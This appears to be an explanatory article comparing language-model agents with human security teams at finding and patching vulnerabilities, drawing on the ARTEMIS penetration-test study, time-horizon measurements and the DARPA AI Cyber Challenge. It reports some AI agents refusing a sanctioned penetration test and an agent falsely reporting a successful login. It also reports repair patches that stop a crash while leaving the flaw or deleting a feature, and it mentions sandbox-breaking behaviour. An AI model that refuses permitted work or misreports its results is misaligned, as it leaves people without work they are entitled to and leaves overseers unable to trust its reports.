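# How well language models find, explain and fix security flaws compared with experienced engineering teams

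## How flaws are found and fixed, and how to compare a model with a team

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do something its owners forbid, such as handing over another person's messages or running a stranger's program. An ordinary bug, such as a page that prints badly or an app that closes unexpectedly, has no such use. For decades, specialists found and removed vulnerabilities with tools they had built for the purpose. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing part of this work. They read source code, test suspected flaws, write reports and propose fixes. Comparing them with an experienced engineering team takes more than one number, because the job has several stages and a model or team can do well at one and badly at the next.

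### One flaw, from suspicion to release

Suppose a photo viewer lets each picture have a caption. The picture file begins with a number that gives the caption's length in bytes. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in the number of bytes given in the file without checking that they fit. Captions of up to 64 bytes cause no trouble, but if the number is 200, the program writes 136 bytes past the end of the space, overwriting whatever is stored there. Engineers call this a buffer overflow.

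Someone reading the code notices that the comparison is missing and suspects a flaw. There may be no flaw, because another part of the program may already reject long captions. A proof of concept is an input or small program that shows a reported flaw is real. Here, a picture with a 200-byte caption is enough. If the viewer crashes, the overflow exists. It is harder to tell whether an attacker could do more than crash the viewer. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide gap between a crash and a working exploit, which is an input that uses the flaw to do what an attacker wants.

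If the viewer's makers did not know of the flaw until now, it is a zero-day. The report goes to the maintainers, who are responsible for the project and decide which changes go in. They triage the report by deciding whether it is true, how serious the flaw is and who should deal with it. Seriousness depends on facts far from the faulty line of code. Any stranger can reach the flaw if an email program uses the same code to open pictures automatically, but almost nobody can if the only pictures come from the owner's own camera. Models often misjudge how serious a flaw is. Of 27 findings by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that people had checked, 14 were given the wrong severity, and the model had overstated 13 of those, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

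The next step is the patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The viewer should refuse any file whose number is larger than 64. This takes one line of code, but a programmer can still get it wrong in at least two ways. The function that draws thumbnails may contain the same mistake, so a patch to the main window leaves the second path open. Or the programmer may write "64 or more" instead of "more than 64", which makes the viewer refuse valid captions of exactly 64 bytes. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) counts a patch as successful only if it closes every known path to the flaw and does not wrongly change what the program does.

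*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), written by curl's lead developer, describes how the project handles security reports. curl is a widely used open-source tool for moving data over the internet. Its team of seven long-standing maintainers received three or four reports a week and usually sent a first reply within an hour. Assessing a report took between a few hours and several days. The team dismissed most reports and moved others to the public bug tracker as ordinary bugs. For the few that remained, the team and the reporter agreed on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and drafted a first patch, partly to test whether they had understood the problem.

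The team then added fixes for low- and medium-severity flaws to the public code without mentioning security, which gave the fixes weeks of testing. It held back fixes for more serious flaws until about 48 hours before the release, so that attackers had less time to study them. The team also wrote an advisory that explained the mistake and listed the affected versions, and it reserved a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of confirmed vulnerabilities. It warned the makers of open-source operating systems about a week before the release and made everything public on release day.

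So spotting the missing comparison is the first of many steps, and the later ones can lag far behind. When Anthropic published its technical report on Mythos Preview, over 99% of the vulnerabilities the company had found with it were still unpatched.

### How expert teams search

In code review, the oldest method, a second person reads each change before it goes in. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers, has over 30 million lines of code. Each change to it goes through a public mailing list and the maintainers of the part being changed. Reviewers understand what the code is for, but they get tired and mostly read what has just changed.

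Static analysis tools do part of the code reading automatically, without running the code. In the photo viewer, such a tool could trace the length from the file to the line that does the copying and report that nothing checks it in between. These tools tend to report too many flaws rather than too few. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites evaluations with false-alarm rates from a few per cent to over 40%, and a survey in which only about a fifth of developers actively used such tools.

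A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches code earlier inputs didn't, and alter it further. Engineers usually add a sanitizer, a built-in check that halts the program at the first invalid memory access. If a photo viewer crashes on oversized captions, a fuzzer would probably find the flaw quite soon. It would miss a flaw that shows a private album to the wrong person, because nothing crashes. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), flaws like this, called logic bugs, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

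Teams also pay outsiders to look for flaws. In an audit, hired specialists examine the code for a fixed period. Ciocarlie and colleagues note that successful attacks are often the joint work of people who each know one subdomain deeply, and that such people are scarce. A bug bounty pays anyone who sends in a valid report, which attracts many more searchers but also gives the team many reports to sort. The curl programme had received almost 600 reports in a little over six years.

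### How an agent searches

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model outputs a command, software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input. The software around the model is called the harness, or the scaffold in some papers. It supplies tools, splits up the work and checks the findings. A harness can be very simple. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the program being tested and its source code in a container with no internet connection, then prompted the model with little more than a request to find a security flaw.

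On the photo viewer, an agent would read the copying function and hypothesize that a long caption overruns the space. It would write a small script to produce a picture with a 200-byte caption, run the viewer on it and read the crash message. If the viewer didn't crash, the agent might add a line that prints the length at each stage, and find that an earlier function cuts captions short. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a more structured routine. Its agents first map the program and its entry points, then choose which components and kinds of flaw to pursue. They then propose specific flaws and test each one, either by running an input or by handing the claim to another agent. Confirmed findings go on to diagnosis and repair. Testing suits agents well because an exploit is hard to build but easy to check, and an agent loses little by failing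 many times.

The second pass largely determines how many false reports reach a human. In OpenAnt, the system that Korda and Evron built, ordinary program analysis first discards code that outside input cannot reach. For OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much internet traffic, this cut 15,232 functions to 390, and a model then narrowed those to 49. A stronger model assessed each of the 49. In the second pass, the model played a remote attacker who had a browser but no administrator's password or access to the server, and who had to harm someone else. This pass also covered code that the first had rated safe, so it could catch missed flaws as well as remove false alarms. OpenAnt then ran live tests in a sealed container on any findings that still looked plausible.

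False positives can remain even when agents run a proof of concept for every flaw they report. Bajaj and colleagues ran agents on about 25 web applications, and the agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a proof of concept they had run. An automated triage pass removed half of the reports, but the researchers still found many false positives among the rest. Some of the reported flaws existed only in the test set-up. In another case, the proof of concept correctly showed that one user could see a second user's data, but the business had intended both users to see it.

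Agents and the older tools also overlap. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the model debuggers and fuzzers along with the code, but no special instructions. An agent that is being compared with a fuzzer is therefore sometimes using a fuzzer itself.

Six names recur in the evidence. Three are models and three are complete systems, with a harness included:

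- Claude Opus 4.6 is a general-purpose Anthropic model from February 2026; Opus 5.5 is a newer one in the same line.
- Claude Mythos Preview is an earlier restricted Anthropic model. Mythos 5 replaced it in June 2026, according to Poireault (2026), in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, and the current version is Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same model as the public Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards.
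- GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on November 5, 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is a current, restricted variant of the general model GPT-6 Astra, trained to find and validate exploitable flaws.
- Big Sleep is Google's agent for finding flaws, and in October 2026 it was checking new code in Chrome's JavaScript engine once a day, according to Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*.
- Codex Security is OpenAI's tool for finding flaws and suggesting fixes; it went into preview in March 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.
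- AISLE's analyser is a commercial AI code-checking tool from the security company AISLE.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well people or software find flaws. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of the flaws present that are found.

Say someone plants 20 flaws in a program and gives it to two searchers. The first sends in 25 reports, of which 15 are right and 10 are false alarms. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. The second sends in 8 reports, all right, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%. If each report takes two hours to check, the maintainers spend 50 hours on the first searcher's reports, which miss 5 flaws, and 16 hours on the second's, which miss 12. A bank might well prefer the first searcher, while three volunteers who run a project in their evenings might prefer the second.

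Researchers can measure precision in real software by checking every report. They can't measure recall, the share of all existing flaws that a model finds, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that one security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. This shows that the other models' recall was incomplete, but not how many flaws Mythos also missed.

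Two searches of the same code allow a rough estimate of how many flaws it contains. If one search finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second search found a third of the flaws that the first did. If it also found a third of all the flaws, the code contains about 60. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, which is doubtful here. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, and too high if each tends to find flaws the other misses.

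Recall can usually be measured only where someone planted the flaws or already has a list of them. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test uses a list of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Pogorelec reports scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. These scores measure recall on flaws that were already known, and they don't count false alarms.

Lists have other problems. Models train on public code and public vulnerability reports, so a model may be recalling an answer. Korda and Evron cite an analysis of programming tests in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on problems that had leaked into training data. They also cite a study of common vulnerability datasets in which between 20% and 71% of the labels were wrong. Tests with planted flaws can contain shortcuts, as in one standard suite of over 80,000 test cases where the file names reveal the type of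 flaw.

### What a fair comparison must fix

A model and a team should search the same version of the same code if their results are to be compared, but many published successes come from projects where no team was searching alongside the model.

Time and budget are harder to match. A hundred copies of an agent can work in parallel overnight, so matching hours on the clock or hours of labour means little. Money is the natural common unit, but even cost comparisons can be unreliable. Groß declined to compare cost per bug between Big Sleep and the fuzzer Fuzzilli because Google had not optimised either one for cost. A fair comparison would also include each side's triage costs.

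Access matters a great deal, and it covers whatever a searcher can see and use, including source code, documentation, test machines, and colleagues who can answer a question. While examining the built-in software of small devices, an agent run by Bajaj and colleagues asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer and suggested brands and models. When the agent worked on a Linux flaw, it was stuck for two days on one obstacle to a working exploit until a human expert supplied the way around it. A result like that should be credited to both the agent and the expert. A model's access also depends on its safeguards, since the public Fable 5.2 blocks some of the security work that Mythos 5.2 will do.

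Both sides also need the same definition of a valid finding, set before counting begins. In Groß's comparison of a model with a fuzzer, the model had more reports overall, the fuzzer had more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, and the model had slightly more vulnerabilities that led to a fix. Counting duplicates, harmless crashes or flaws that exist only in a test set-up can change which side comes out ahead.

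Few real cases meet all of these conditions, and the most striking results tend to meet the fewest. By February 2026 Anthropic had validated more than 500 high-severity flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in open-source software. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that some had gone unnoticed for decades, despite years of fuzzing. These findings alone don't show that the model can find flaws that people cannot.

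A flaw's age shows that anyone who looked either missed it or kept quiet about it, but not how many people looked or for how long. Bajaj and colleagues describe a flaw that remained in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, from September 2023 to March 2026. A comment in the code stated that the program should reuse a piece of memory if it was large enough, but the comparison just below it was reversed. The researchers call the flaw trivial to spot for anyone who reads those lines and knows what to look for. A fuzzer would have had difficulty finding it, because it would have had to vary the memory sizes and the incoming network data together. The flaw probably lasted because of a lack of attention rather than ability.

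Other old flaws are hard for everyone to find. A Linux flaw from the same paper lasted over four years. It was triggered only when two very different paths through one part of the kernel, one that sends data and one that changes settings, ran at nearly the same instant. Fuzzers received no feedback showing that they were close to it, and few experts review code for timing problems. The agent had an advantage because it could connect the relevant functions and steer a fuzzer towards them. But nobody had shown that a team of kernel experts would fail if given the same assignment.

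The way flaws are selected can also bias a comparison toward either the model or the team. A collection of flaws that survived for decades leaves out those people caught early, so people score zero on it by construction. A catalogue of known vulnerabilities contains only flaws that a person or tool caught, so a model that rediscovers 89.6% of them is compared with a record that is 100% by definition. Neither set can rank a model against a team, which requires people and agents to work on the same systems under the same rules.

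## Ten professional testers and AI agents on one university network

Penetration testers attack an organisation's systems with its permission and report how they got in. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional testers and several AI agents test the same live network from the same kind of machine. The study meets more of the conditions for a fair comparison than most published reports of AI success.

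The target was the computer science network of a large research university. It had about 8,000 hosts (machines with their own network address) in 12 subnets, five of which outsiders could reach only through the university's VPN. Most hosts ran Unix-like systems, but there were also a few Windows machines and many embedded devices. The university scanned for known vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for fixing them. Every participant received an account with a student's permissions.

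The researchers recruited through word of mouth, security communities and professional organisations, and chose ten people using a questionnaire about training, certificates and published discoveries. Four had found critical vulnerabilities in applications with at least 500,000 users, and one of those four ran a testing firm. Each of the ten received a flat $2,000 and agreed to work at least ten hours within four days of access. ARTEMIS, the harness the researchers built for the study, ran for 16 hours, but they counted only the first ten hours.

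Each valid finding earned between 1 point (informational) and 8 points (critical) for severity, plus points for difficulty based on two ratings out of ten, one for how hard the flaw was to detect and one for how hard it was to exploit. A tester who exploited the flaw got the sum of both ratings, while one who only confirmed it got the detection rating minus a fifth of the exploitation rating. For example, a default password on a server's management system was a critical flaw rated 3 on both scales, so a tester earned 14 points for logging in with it and 10.4 for only confirming it.

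| Rank | Participant | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tester 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Tester 2 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Tester 4 | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 5 | Tester 5 | 7 | 100% | 68.4 |
| 6 | Tester 3 | 7 | 100% | 65.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 8 | Tester 8 | 4 | 100% | 53.0 |
| 9 | Tester 9 | 6 | 83% | 48.0 |
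| 10 | Tester 10 | 6 | 100% | 39.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 12 | Tester 6 | 4 | 75% | 26.4 |
| 13 | Tester 7 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Three more agents, Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo, found nothing.

The mixed-model ARTEMIS found 9 valid vulnerabilities and outscored nine of the ten professionals. Its high rank doesn't depend on the scoring formula, since it would still come second on seriousness alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings. Chance is a bigger concern, because each configuration has one score and the researchers say their sample was too small for proper statistical tests.

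### Why the harness mattered so much

ARTEMIS first writes a long, nested to-do list. A supervisor model works through the list, starts sub-agents on particular targets, reads their logs and keeps notes. For each job, a separate module writes instructions for the sub-agent, including which tools might help and what is out of bounds. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once, and about three on average.

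Findings then pass to a triage module. It checks that each one describes a plausible vulnerability, within the permitted network, that ARTEMIS has not already reported. It next tries to reproduce the flaw, then rates its severity and writes the final report. A finding that fails a check goes back to the supervisor with the reason.

Models often treat a job as finished when plenty of time remains. ARTEMIS then summarises the progress so far, clears the model's working text and starts a new session. The version that came second also changed its supervisor model between sessions, using five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its sub-agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The other version used GPT-5 throughout.

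The older harnesses had no such way to keep going. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the human testers kept submitting findings for as long as they worked. Codex and CyAgent mostly reported what an ordinary network scanner finds, sometimes with one extra step. Incalmo, which follows a rigid plan, stalled while still surveying the network. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. ARTEMIS ran on the same models without any refusals, so the refusals depended on the harness and its prompts as well as on the model.

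GPT-5 came seventh, eleventh or last depending on which harness it ran in. In CyAgent it scored below every professional in the study, but in ARTEMIS it outscored half of them. ARTEMIS helped GPT-5 organise many hours of work on a big, untidy target, but did not make it more knowledgeable. On Cybench, a set of short, self-contained security puzzles that hardly test such organisation, the model solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues put down to chance.

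### False alarms and missed flaws

The researchers accepted 69 of the 71 reports from the human testers, and one of the two they rejected was a duplicate. They accepted 9 of 11 from the mixed-model ARTEMIS and 6 of 11 from the GPT-5 version, even though all the ARTEMIS reports had passed the triage module. In one case ARTEMIS wrongly reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had sent it back to the login page with a status code that normally means success. A person using a browser would have seen the login page and known that the login had failed.

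Trouble with graphical interfaces also caused ARTEMIS's most conspicuous miss. Eight of the ten testers found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page in the browser. ARTEMIS looked up known problems with that product, reported two minor configuration faults and moved on. But working from text helped it with one old server, whose management page would not open in modern browsers. The testers who tried the page gave up, while both versions of ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and got in.

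After breaking into a system, the best testers tended to use that access to look for another way in, while ARTEMIS usually reported what it had found and moved on to another target. ARTEMIS was better than the testers at following up leads in parallel. For example, Tester 2 noted a promising directory server but never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS would have sent a sub-agent immediately.

To test whether ARTEMIS had missed flaws for lack of skill, the researchers took four that people had found and it had not, and reran the GPT-5 version with hints of varying detail. It found each flaw at least once. It found three with the most detailed hints and one when given only the name of the machine. These were single attempts, so the exact numbers mean little, but Lin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the agent had more trouble recognising what to look for than carrying out the attack.

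### The price of second place

The study's best-known cost comparison, $18 an hour for an agent against $60 for a professional, uses the version of the agent that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, practically the same as the $60 that the researchers derive from an average American tester's salary.

Cost per valid finding is more informative. The agents were cheaper by this measure, though how much cheaper depends on which costs are counted. Over ten hours, each valid finding cost about $30 with the GPT-5 version and $66 with the mixed one. For the ten professionals, the cost would be about $87 at $60 an hour, or nearly $290 at the flat fee the study actually paid. These figures exclude the researcher who watched the agents at all times and the work of weeding out false reports.

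### Ten individuals are not a team

The ten testers worked alone and found 49 different vulnerabilities between them. Most testers found the same two, but nearly all the others were found by only one or two people. If the testers had pooled their results, they would have had 49 vulnerabilities to ARTEMIS's 9. A real team would also have divided up the network and shared useful discoveries. Ten runs of ARTEMIS might also have found more in total than one run did, but nobody tried this.

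Conditions also differed from normal work. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, and the university's IT staff knew about this one and allowed actions they would otherwise have blocked. The researchers also designed a second version of their harness after studying how Tester 2 approached the same network, so the agent may have benefited somewhat from a professional's experience.

The larger gap is between probing a network and reading a large codebase. Most of the findings were default passwords, folders open to anyone, or old software with published vulnerabilities. Only one valid finding scored above 4 out of 10 for difficulty of detection, where 4 means that public tools and careful manual searching could find it. Attackers do use these flaws, but finding them takes breadth and patience, whereas finding a new flaw in a heavily tested program may require understanding how two distant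 functions interact. A high rank in this test is weak evidence that a person or an agent can find flaws of that second kind.

### Measuring models against experts' time

The models in ARTEMIS date from 2025, and several generations have been released since. Most newer evidence comes from studies with a different design, in which researchers time experts on a fixed set of tasks and then test which of those tasks a model can complete.

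The usual summary is a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human time, at which a model succeeds with a given probability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, devised it for software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, averages their successful times, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. In simplified form:

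chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it is a mistake to compare one group's 80% figure with another's 50% figure. h is measured in the time a person would need, not the time the model works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

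In June 2025 Sean Peters applied the method to offensive security and found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models (Peters 2025, *extending cyber task horizons*). Peters later founded Lyptus Research, which ran a larger study with ten security professionals and 291 tasks. Lyptus put Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at roughly three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The two results don't fit a single trend, because going from 6 minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, which would take around two years at that rate, and the results were only eight months apart. Much of the jump probably comes from the change of method, since Peters's early tests gave each model only one attempt.

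The number of tokens (small chunks of text) that a model is allowed to read and write matters nearly as much. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's result rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the stricter 80% standard and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the token cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. Just over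 a third of the task times come from human attempts, and the rest are expert estimates.

METR reached a similar limit with its software tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), using tasks that were more open-ended or would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the capabilities METR measured were still improving exponentially.

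### How far a time horizon carries over to security work

Doubling times are fairly similar for software and security tasks. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, over roughly the period in which its own security tasks gave 4.7 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

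The horizons themselves are much less certain. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying a horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is far easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

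An eight-hour horizon is also not equivalent to a full day of a security engineer's work. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and an engineer who knows the code would often be quicker. A search through a large program may not count as a long task, because METR excludes work that splits into independent pieces. Its example is looking for needles in a ten-million-word haystack. Much of vulnerability hunting can be split this way, so a model with a short horizon can do a lot of it if someone runs enough copies. Building a working exploit, where each failure changes what to try next, is closer to what a horizon measures.

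Tasks with checkable answers also don't measure false alarms. Each AISI task contains a weakness, and a model that pursues three wrong ideas before finding it still passes. On the university network, someone had to spend time on each wrong idea that reached a report, and there was no answer key to show when to stop looking. METR found a similar problem when it tried tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. That work was research rather than security, but triage and severity ratings also call for judgement, so they probably have the same problem to some extent.

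Simulated networks come closer to the ARTEMIS setting. AISI built one called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Current models seem much less limited by whatever held agents back on the university network in 2025.

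### A reporter finds a flaw in six hours

In all of these tests, the model works alone. In November 2026 the journalist Greg Otto, who had no coding experience, instead looked for a vulnerability himself with help from two free models. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how he found, tested and reported one in six hours. It was in WPIDE, a WordPress file manager and code editor with more than 40,000 active installations. An outside security service confirmed the report within 24 hours, and the flaw now has a CVE.

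The flaw is a cross-site request forgery, which lets an attacker use a logged-in administrator's browser to make changes the administrator didn't intend. The article's summary line calls it critical, but Otto doubts it will become one of the year's big security stories.

Otto wanted software that people actually use but that thousands of researchers hadn't already examined. Google's Gemini suggested plugins, particularly ones that handle files. He then followed its instructions on what to install and which piece of code to search for, at first without knowing what the terms meant. Gemini supplied nearly all the technical knowledge. Otto chose the goal, persisted and decided to report the flaw responsibly, and specialists who received his report judged whether the flaw was real.

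One success is weak evidence, especially when the person reporting it might not have published a failure. But controlled work supports the same conclusion. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes trials in which people, including some with a security background, struggled with hard practice challenges even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. By 2026, people with no security background could solve all of them with an agent.

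This is good evidence that models help beginners do more, but it doesn't show that a beginner with a model can match Tester 1, who found 13 vulnerabilities on a network that the university scanned every month. The hint trials offer a clue about what an expert gains from a model. ARTEMIS could exploit flaws it had overlooked once someone told it what to look for, which is the kind of help an experienced tester can give and Otto could not.

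## Automatic repair, from the DARPA contest of 2025 to the patch tests of 2026

The testers and agents on the university network had to find and prove flaws, but not fix them. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2023 to 2025, tested repair on a large scale. Teams built systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities in real open-source programs without human help. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them, so a single unhandled failure could end a team's contest.

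Forty-two teams entered the contest, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the organisers' database and the teams' code. Several of these researchers belong to Team Atlanta, which won. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities across 24 programs, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that they couldn't have been in a language model's training data. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models over about 143 hours.

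A proof of concept earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. Teams also earned points for judging whether a static analysis tool's warning was correct, and for linking each proof of concept to the patch for the same flaw. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score on a task, but the penalty was small at first, and a system with half its submissions wrong lost only 6%.

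Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

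The planted flaws weren't especially hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, without a language model, on the same programs and found 34 of the 63. The contest systems found another 22, mostly in tasks that pointed them to a recent change. The final ranking reflects reliability as much as skill at repair. Building Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled the systems that finished second and third.

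DARPA's best-known cost figure is about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any success as a task, including a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a correct link between them. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, which at $152 each comes to nearly 2,400 successes. Seven systems could hardly have had that many distinct successes on 63 planted flaws and a couple of dozen real ones, so the total almost certainly includes duplicates. One system submitted more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw. Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,300 each, but that includes all the searching and seven teams' overlapping work, so neither figure is the price of a repair.

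### The repair loop

Suppose someone gives a repair agent the photo viewer's source code and the picture with the 200-byte caption. The agent builds the viewer with a sanitizer on and opens the picture. The viewer crashes, and the sanitizer reports which line wrote past the end of the space. It also prints the crash trace, a list of the functions the program was running when it crashed.

To find the cause, the agent then reads the functions on the trace, searches the rest of the code for where the length comes from, and may use a debugger to follow it through the program. It changes the code, for example by making the viewer reject any length above 64, and rebuilds the viewer. If the viewer compiles, the agent opens the bad picture again. If the viewer no longer crashes, the agent runs the project's own tests. When any step fails, the error message goes back into the model's input and the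 agent tries again.

Fuzzers suit this loop well because each crash they report comes with an input that reproduces it. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024) describes an early agent of this kind, CodeRover-S. Its developers adapted an existing coding agent to repair flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. By August 2023, OSS-Fuzz had identified over 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects.

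All seven finalists in the DARPA contest used a version of the loop. Four used one component to diagnose the cause of the flaw and then another to write the patch. Team Atlanta ran eight repair agents with different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed. Shellphish, a university team, fuzzed each patched program for another five minutes to check whether the flaw could still be reached another way. All of Shellphish's submitted patches were correct, but it earned less than a third of the winner's points for patching.

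A repair agent also needs the right code in its input. Before the final, Team Atlanta ran an off-the-shelf agent 20 times on a flaw in the web server Nginx, and only 5 of the patches compiled. When the team added two type definitions from elsewhere in the program to the model's input, 18 of 20 compiled (Team Atlanta, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026).

The crash trace matters even more. The finalists and the two simpler agents that Zhang and colleagues tried all failed to patch the same seven Java flaws. Four of these were infinite loops, in which the program hangs and the trace gives little indication of why.

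### A patch that stops the crash and leaves the flaw

A patch can pass every step of the loop and still be wrong, because the proof of concept is a single input and the project's tests may not cover the case that matters. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language.

mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. Functions take arguments, the values they work on. If a call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler passes them separately. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them into a list and passes the list. The virtual machine counts the arguments to work out which of the two to expect.

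Some assignments add two values to the argument count, so for these the compiler should start packing arguments into a list when there are 13 ordinary ones. One line of the compiler used 14 instead. With exactly 13, the compiler passed 15 separate values. The virtual machine required a list, so it treated the first value as a list's address and read memory outside the permitted area.

mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent, whose crash report pointed to the virtual machine, added a check there that the first value really was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler was still passing the arguments wrongly. The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent had protected only one, so a similar assignment to another type of object still caused the invalid read. Worse, the first value might happen to be a genuine list. The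 virtual machine would then unpack that list as though it held all the arguments, and the program would carry on with the wrong data and no error message.

Other patches remove a feature along with the flaw. Buttercup, the Trail of Bits contest system, did this in nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic. It stopped an overflow from crashing the program by deleting the entire block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

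### PatchBench

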